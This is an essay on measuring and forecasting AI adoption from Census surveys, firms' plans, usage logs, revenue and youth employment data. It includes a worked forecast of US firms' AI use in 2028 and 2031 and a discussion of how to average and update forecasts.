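Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers tasks such as accounting and marketing. With the new question, the reported share in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, from about 5 to 12 percent. In professional services it rose from about 23 to 33 percent. Anyone who joined the old and new figures into one series would mistake the change of question for a surge in AI use.

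A forecaster can measure growth before and after the change, but not across it. The Bureau could have made the two series comparable by asking each version of the question to half of its sample for a few months.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the survey changed again on 19 October 2026, when, following an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The explanation in brackets may prevent confusion, but some firms that use an ordinary chatbot may hesitate to say they use super intelligence. A fall in reported use in the first results after the change would therefore be weak evidence that firms had stopped using AI.

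The old series had also produced an apparent false alarm. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. Only about 440 such firms answer each survey, so the margin of error is around 3 percentage points. Averaging six surveys made the chart more precise, but the fall was still close to what chance alone can produce. The decline may have been real, but under the broader question, use at these firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October.

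### Firms' own plans

The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which gives a forecast that can be checked. According to TechInformed, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared the answers with actual use six months later.

In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14 percent. Adoption later exceeded expectations, and then the gap narrowed. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change from 18 percent would have been about 3 points too low.

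Newer figures are also close. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20 to 23 percent of firms surveyed from December 2025 to early May 2026 expected to use AI within six months. Weighting Willison's averages for each firm size by the number of firms of that size gives about 23 percent by early October.

Firms' plans to use AI are the best-tested early indicator here, though they look only six months ahead and the record covers only three years. The tests also compare totals, so individual firms' errors can cancel out. If 5 in 100 firms drop their plans and 5 others adopt AI unexpectedly, the total is right even though ten firms were wrong. In the latest comparison, firms in finance and professional services, where AI use is highest, still underestimated how much their use would grow.

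### Usage logs

AI companies' logs record what people do with their products, so they don't rely on people remembering their use or agreeing on what counts as AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's records to estimate that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. More than 70 percent of messages had nothing to do with work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The study covered consumer accounts but not the accounts that firms buy for their staff.

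Anthropic's logs show a different pattern of use because its Claude models have different users. Appel and colleagues found that 36 percent of conversations on Claude's website and app concerned computing and mathematics. This is far higher than the share of workers in those fields, partly because Claude is popular with programmers.

Microsoft tries to estimate use of all generative AI products by adjusting its own data for differences in devices and internet access. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) put use at 28 percent of working-age Americans in the second half of 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey found that about 50 percent of people were using generative AI outside work in November. The estimates may differ because Microsoft's adjustments miss many users, or because people report use too rare to appear in its data.

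Usage logs broken down by occupation can also help predict AI use in a country that has no good survey. Suppose half of office workers and 10 percent of other workers use AI. We would then expect 34 percent of workers to use it in a country where 60 percent of jobs are in offices, and 18 percent in a country where only 20 percent are. If actual use in the second country is only 10 percent, something other than its mix of jobs is probably limiting use, such as language, price or poor internet access.

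All three companies sell AI and choose which figures to publish. A log of one product also can't distinguish people who are new to AI from people who switched from another product. If a million people moved from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's log would show growth and OpenAI's a decline, although the number of people using AI would be the same.

### Revenue

Revenue measures what customers pay, so casual use inflates it less than it inflates user counts. AI developers usually quote revenue as a run rate, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion to $2 billion over a year, the run rate at the end is $24 billion, but revenue for the year is only about $17 billion.

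The figures also differ in how well they are sourced. The 2025 figure of over $20 billion, up from $6 billion in 2024, came from OpenAI's chief financial officer (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). The later figure of nearly $70 billion came from unnamed sources (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026), and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Less than seven weeks earlier, the Business Times had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion. An increase of about three quarters in that time would be extraordinary, and the two reports may not have measured the same thing.

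Anthropic's latest figure is also uncertain, because Reuters attributed it to a single source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). In May, Clubic reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. That means they roughly tripled in three months, since tripling four times gives 81.

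A named executive risks more by giving a false figure than an anonymous source does, but both may want investors to think well of the company. Audited accounts would be better evidence, though they are published later.

Revenue can also grow much faster than the number of users. The share of American firms using AI grew by only a few percentage points in the first half of 2026, while reported revenue rose sharply. Existing customers may have spent far more, or much of the growth may have come from consumers and other countries. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could justify the large investments in AI. In that case revenue would be a good indicator of AI's commercial success but a poor one of how many industries use it.

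### Depth of use and results

Most people who use AI still use it lightly. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms in four countries used AI, but executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

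Among the Goldman Sachs alumni, only 18 percent of the businesses that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. But the share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026, while the share who used it to write marketing material fell from 74 to 65 percent. Financial planning is more central to a business than advertising copy, so this shift is a better sign of deeper use than the overall adoption rate.

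Larger firms are also using AI more deeply. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This could be due to the productivity J-curve or to a lack of useful results.

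The share of firms reporting a profit gain from AI is a crude measure because it counts a gain of 0.1 percent the same as a gain of 10 percent. It would still be 37 percent if every firm that benefited had doubled its gain. McKinsey advises firms on AI, and the figure relies on the firms' own judgment of the effects. Asking how large the gain was and comparing users with similar firms that had not adopted AI would be more informative.

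Executives expect AI to affect their firms more over the next three years. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Nobody has yet been able to test these predictions. Firms have a better record of predicting whether they will use AI, but that does not show that they can predict its effects.

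A firm's reason for adopting AI might help to predict its results. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with later productivity in their industries. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms more often adopted AI to expand their range of goods or services. Adopting AI to automate labour was not linked to a significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth. The data were limited, and the AI of those years was very different from today's.

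### Employment of young workers

Any effect on employment may appear first among young people, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. The best-known series comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Their *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Exposed occupations are those in which AI could do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service.

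A gap of this kind does not measure how many jobs disappeared. The gap is 19 percent if employment in exposed occupations falls from 100 to 90 while employment in the comparison group rises from 100 to 111, but also if exposed employment stays at 100 and the comparison group grows to 123. Some of the workers missing from exposed occupations may have lost a job or failed to get one, but others may have chosen a different occupation.

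Several other changes could have produced at least part of the gap:

- The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made investors less willing to fund technology companies.
- Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back.
- From 2022, a tax rule made American firms spread their deductions for software development over several years, which raised the immediate cost of employing programmers.

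These explanations fit software best, so a similar gap in customer service would count against them. Stable employment among older workers in the same occupations would also be some evidence that AI is a cause, but not conclusive, since firms cutting costs for any reason often start by hiring fewer beginners. A stronger test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms in the same industry that did not. If young workers fared equally badly in both groups, AI would probably not be the main cause.

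The gap is compatible with executives' reports that AI has had little effect on employment. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2 percent of a firm's staff, a 19 percent shortfall among them would reduce its workforce by only about 0.4 percent, which an executive could easily miss or attribute to a slow year.

### The indicators compared

Only the six-month lead for firms' plans comes from a direct test. The other leads in the table are judgements, except for the comparison of patents with earnings calls.

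| Indicator | What it measures | Latest value | Likely lead | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventive activity | Machine learning took off in the early 1990s or 2005, depending on the rule | From 13 years before earnings calls to 5 years after | The take-off is clear only years later |
| Earnings calls | What executives discuss with investors | AI took off in 2015 | Little over job advertisements | Mentioning AI costs nothing |
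| Job advertisements | Demand for people to work with a technology | 491,252 mentioned machine learning in 2010–2019 | Probably months or years before effects on output | Employers stop naming ordinary technology |
| Use by individuals | Trial and regular use | 62% in the US (May 2026), about a quarter of them daily | Probably ahead of official use by firms | Includes very light use |
| Firms' plans | Expected use in six months | 20–23% of US firms (December 2025 to May 2026) | Six months before use | Short record |
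| Use by firms | Breadth of adoption | About 23% of US firms (October 2026) | Probably years before effects on output | The question changed twice |
| Usage logs | Recorded use of AI products | 28% of working-age Americans (late 2025, Microsoft) | Little over surveys, but faster to collect | Companies choose what to publish |
| Revenue | Paid use | OpenAI: over $20 billion (2025, company); near $70 billion (September 2026, unnamed sources) | Probably ahead of effects on output | A few heavy users can dominate |
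| Use of agents | Depth of adoption | 40% of large firms expanding use (2026) | Probably ahead of profits | Firms judge their own progress |
| Operating profit | Results for firms | 37% report some effect (2026) | Little or none | Ignores the size of the effect |
| Employment of young workers | Effect on hiring | 19% below peers in the most exposed occupations (2026) | Possibly ahead of wider job losses | Other causes could explain it |

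## Combining the evidence into a forecast and updating it

The indicators often disagree, and none of them is a forecast. The following procedure turns them into one that other people can check:

1. Define an outcome that somebody measures, and a date.
2. Write down two simple forecasts, one that assumes no change and one that extends the trend.
3. Find out how comparable technologies spread from a similar starting point (the base rate).
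4. Adjust for missing complements and for leading indicators.
5. Give a range as well as a central figure.
6. State in advance which results would change the forecast.
7. Score it against the two simple forecasts.

A forecaster who writes down the simple forecasts first can see how much of the final figure comes from judgement. The share of American firms that use AI is a good example, because the Census Bureau publishes a new figure every two weeks.

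### US firms' use of AI in 2028 and 2031

The forecast outcome needs an exact definition. The Census figure for business AI use was 25 percent in early November 2026, but the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September. Payment data cover only firms whose payments are visible, and these may differ from other employers. The example uses the Census question about AI in any business function. It averages six surveys at a time because, as Willison explains, each firm in the panel answers only once every twelve weeks.

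The survey results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* averaged 17.9 percent around late December 2025 and 23.3 percent around late August 2026. The task is to forecast the same average for late August of 2028 and 2031.

A forecaster also needs a rule for changes in the wording of a survey question. When the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent (IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. Nobody has established that the new wording caused these shifts. The example forecast is fitted only to surveys from before the rewording, and it treats the new question as equivalent unless the Bureau declares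 otherwise.

The no-change forecast is 23 percent for both dates. Such forecasts can be hard to beat. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6 percent reported no change, and two years later, when far more firms used AI, 95.7 percent did. But a no-change forecast is a poor one for AI use itself. It would recently have been about 3 points too low after six months, as the test of firms' plans showed.

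The trend is a rise of 5.4 points in 36 weeks, or 7.9 points a year. The table shows this trend extended in a straight line and along logistic curves with three ceilings. For comparison, it also shows what a forecaster would have calculated in July 2026 from just two rounded figures, 18 percent in November 2025 and 22 percent in July.

| Forecast | Two figures: 2028 (%) | Two figures: 2031 (%) | Averages: 2028 (%) | Averages: 2031 (%) |
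|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Straight line | 34 | 52 | 39 | 63 |
| Logistic, ceiling 40% | 32 | 38 | 35 | 39 |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 35 | 51 | 40 | 55 |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 37 | 62 | 44 | 73 |

The curves give fairly similar forecasts for 2028 because they all pass through the same two points and rise at similar speeds just afterward. They differ in when growth slows. The inflection point came at 20 percent, in the spring of 2026, if the ceiling is 40 percent, and comes at 45 percent, in late 2028, if the ceiling is 90 percent. By 2031 the first curve is almost flat and the second has had five years of rapid growth, so they are more than 30 percentage points apart.

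Two rounded figures are also too little data to support a five-year forecast. "18 percent" could mean 17.5 to 18.5, and "22 percent" could mean 21.5 to 22.5, so the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points. Rounding alone could therefore put a straight-line forecast for July 2031 anywhere from 44 to 60 percent. Chance adds more uncertainty. The Census figure fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two successive surveys early in 2026, then rose to 18.2 in the next. Better averages and less than three more months of data raised the straight-line forecast for 2031 from 52 to 63 percent, and only about one point of that increase comes from the slightly later target date.

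Older data are of limited help because the survey question has changed. Under the previous question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. Allen reports growth of 68 percent in the year to September 2025, while the averages since then imply about 47 percent a year. A slowdown like this would fit a low ceiling, but the new question covers more kinds of use, and the added kinds may have been growing at a different rate all along.

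We can estimate a base rate from the speeds at which two earlier technologies spread, assuming a ceiling of 100 percent. Electricity went from 9 to 53 percent of manufacturing horsepower between 1909 and 1929. At that pace, AI use would reach 28 percent of firms in 2028 and 36 percent in 2031. At the pace of hybrid corn in a district with a slope of 1.00, it would reach 69 and 98 percent in those years. AI is spreading at a speed between the two. Both earlier technologies succeeded, and their figures are shares of horsepower and land instead of firms. A proper base rate would be the share of business technologies that, once used by a quarter of firms, reached half of firms within five years.

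The main adjustment for complements concerns small firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms, and about 23 percent of them use AI. If every larger firm adopted AI tomorrow and use among small firms didn't change, the overall share would rise only to about 27 percent. Announcements by large companies are therefore a poor guide to the overall share, which depends mostly on whether small firms such as shops, builders and dentists find a use for AI, perhaps because it comes with software they already pay for.

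Firms' plans are the best available leading indicator. According to the Economic Innovation Group, planned use of AI began to rise in August 2024, about six months before actual use did. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 percent of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that. BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Plans can show whether use will keep growing for another six months, but not the level at which it will stop growing.

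We can't determine the ceiling from this evidence, so it seems reasonable to give the three logistic curves weights of 30, 40 and 30 percent. On their weighted average, 40 percent of firms will be using AI in 2028 and 56 percent in 2031. Adoption will not follow any of the curves exactly. If we assume that it typically departs from them by 4 percentage points after two years and 8 points after five, the 80 percent range is 33 to 46 percent in 2028 and 36 to 76 percent in 2031. The same assumptions give a 63 percent chance that more than half of firms will be using AI in late August 2031. The weights and the typical departures are judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

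The next step is to decide how new figures will change the forecast. For late August 2027, the three curves predict 30, 32 and 33 percent. Suppose the result is 33 percent, and that after one year results typically differ from the correct curve by 2 points. Bayes' rule then changes the weights on the curves from 30, 40 and 30 percent to about 15, 45 and 40, which raises the forecast for 2031 from 56 to 60 percent. A full year of data moves the forecast by only 4 points because the curves' predictions for 2027 are so close. A result below 26 or above 37 percent would fit none of the curves well, and the forecaster should then start again.

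Scoring the forecast against simpler ones shows whether the extra work was worthwhile. If the result in 2028 is 38 percent, the forecast of 40 will have missed by 2 points, the straight line by 1 and the forecast of no change by 15. The weights and adjustments would then not have improved on the straight line. One result proves little, so it would help to make similar forecasts for individual industries and firm sizes, although the same shock could cause errors in many of them at once.

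### Averaging and updating

The example averages three curves because nobody knows which is right. The squared errors behind the Brier score show why this helps. If $n$ forecasters give probabilities $f_i$ with an average of $\bar f$, and $o$ is the outcome, then

$$(\bar f-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose one person gives an event a 60 percent chance, another gives it 90 percent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The squared error of their average forecast, 75 percent, is 0.0625. The second person's error was lower still, but nobody could have known beforehand which forecast would be better. If both had said 60 percent, averaging would not have reduced the error.

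Weighting or selecting forecasters by their past accuracy can improve on a simple average. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which forecasts weighted by each person's record outperformed prediction markets, and other work in which small groups chosen for their accuracy beat larger ones. It also cites a study that found no benefit from weighting by past accuracy.

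Their own study examined how accurate forecasters change their minds, using data on 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Those who revised often and in small steps scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and those who made rare, large revisions scored about half a standard deviation worse. Their Brier scores were 0.146 and 0.216 respectively, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

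Forecasters who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. But making everyone's revisions smaller did not help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the last forecasts with every revision 30 percent smaller, the scores became up to 4 percent worse, while revisions 20 to 30 percent larger improved them by 0.3 percent. How often forecasters revised had no relation to the accuracy of their first forecast but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last one. Frequent revisers also read more of the news linked on the site, so the benefit probably came from new information.

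The evidence for training is stronger because the organisers assigned it at random. About an hour of instruction on base rates, combining sources and updating improved accuracy by 8 to 10 percent. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues first reported on the training in 2014.

The questions behind these results were short. Half lasted 81 days or less, and most forecasters made only two forecasts per question. Atanasov and colleagues warn that small updates may suit slowly developing political events better than fields where news arrives in large jumps, such as drug trials. AI partly resembles those fields, since one new model can change several benchmark scores in a day. The study also can't show whether people who are good at three-month questions can forecast adoption five years ahead.

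A long run of revisions in one direction can be correct, though it may look like stubbornness. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that a company will release a product within ten months, with the same chance each month if it hasn't yet been released. If five months pass without a release, her forecast for the original deadline should fall gradually to about 11 percent. She could have predicted that a month without a release would lower her forecast, but not whether the next month would bring one.

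A group's average forecast can also barely move while some members change theirs a lot. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, average forecasts of AI's importance in 2040 rose only slightly over nine months. Yet among participants who answered both times, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. It would be worth asking those people what changed their minds.

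### The AI Futures Project's anchors

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts advanced AI, also combines several kinds of evidence. It anchors its 2026 method on METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up coding.

A forecaster has to judge what level of each anchor corresponds to the outcome. For time horizons, she decides how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer. For the coding speed-up, she decides what multiple would amount to automation, and for revenue, how much customers would pay for a system that could do most office work. She then extends each trend to the level she chose to get a date. If the dates are far apart, at least one of the trends or judgements must be wrong, which she would not discover if she used only one anchor.

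The main objection to this method is that all three anchors may share an error. Suppose each gives a date that is typically wrong by $\sigma$ years, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of the average date is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 years and the errors are unrelated, averaging reduces the typical error to 1.7 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging only reduces it to 2.7 years. A forecaster who assumed the anchors were independent would give a range that was much too narrow.

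The three anchors are probably strongly correlated. Evidence on time horizons and coding speed-ups comes mostly from software, and programmers are also an important source of AI revenue. If progress in software doesn't carry over to other professions, all three anchors could give dates that are too early. All three also depend on continued spending on computing power. Revenue is still a partly separate check, because a model can do well on METR's tasks and be useless to a customer at work.

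Sarma and colleagues view agreement between methods more favourably. They note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They consider these methods independent and think their agreement strengthens the signal, though they add that all have significant limitations. The independence is doubtful, because researchers and market participants see the same charts.

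Evidence from outside software would help most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing. Use of OpenAI's most advanced models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 improved more on professional tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in test gains account for only about 12 percent of the variation in growth. With so few departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. This is weak support for forecasting use from test scores, and the data come from OpenAI, which sells the models.

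The same study shows why a forecast of how many firms will use a technology can miss growth in how much each firm uses it. Between April and November 2026, requests to the advanced models grew 3.5 times per active business user, while all requests grew 1.4 times. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 20 to 25 percent in the Census survey, which would have been little help in forecasting OpenAI's need for computing power.

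### Scanning many fields and studying a few

Nobody can follow this whole procedure for every technology. A practical compromise is to scan many fields briefly, study a few closely, and set fixed triggers for studying the others more closely.

A small team might have 200 hours each quarter. It could spend 50 hours scanning 100 fields for half an hour each, and 120 hours studying four fields closely. The remaining 30 hours would allow six five-hour investigations. If a trigger goes off by mistake in 5 percent of the fields each quarter, the team will have about five false alarms and can still investigate one real change. At 20 percent, false alarms alone would take 100 hours, and the team would probably start to ignore the alarms. The trigger should therefore be as sensitive as the team's spare time allows.

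Triggers should use averages where single figures are noisy. In Kent Applied's figures, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI fell from 21.6 to 18.6 percent in two weeks early in 2026, then rose to 21.8 percent in the next survey. A trigger set for any fall of 2 percentage points would have given a false alarm. A trigger based on the twelve-week average would have been slower but far more reliable.

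How often to scan a field depends on how fast it can change. Annual reviews would have been enough to follow the electrification of factories, but a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments of AI will be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time.

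It also makes sense to use one of the six closer looks on a field chosen at random from those with no alarm. Otherwise the team could make the error that Schwartzstein models and never look at the evidence that would change its mind. Over several years, these random checks would also give a rough idea of how many changes the triggers miss.

Different decisions need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues propose that safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do, while changes to workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs and productivity. They suggest reconsidering long AGI timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

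Both thresholds are sensible, but it may be hard to tell when AI has crossed them. METR's current tasks are so short that a model could manage projects of several weeks without the tests detecting it. AI companies can best measure how much of their own research AI has automated, but they may prefer not to publish the figure. Until someone can measure both independently, a forecaster would do better to set the trigger at a level that existing tests can detect, such as an 80 percent time horizon of eight hours.
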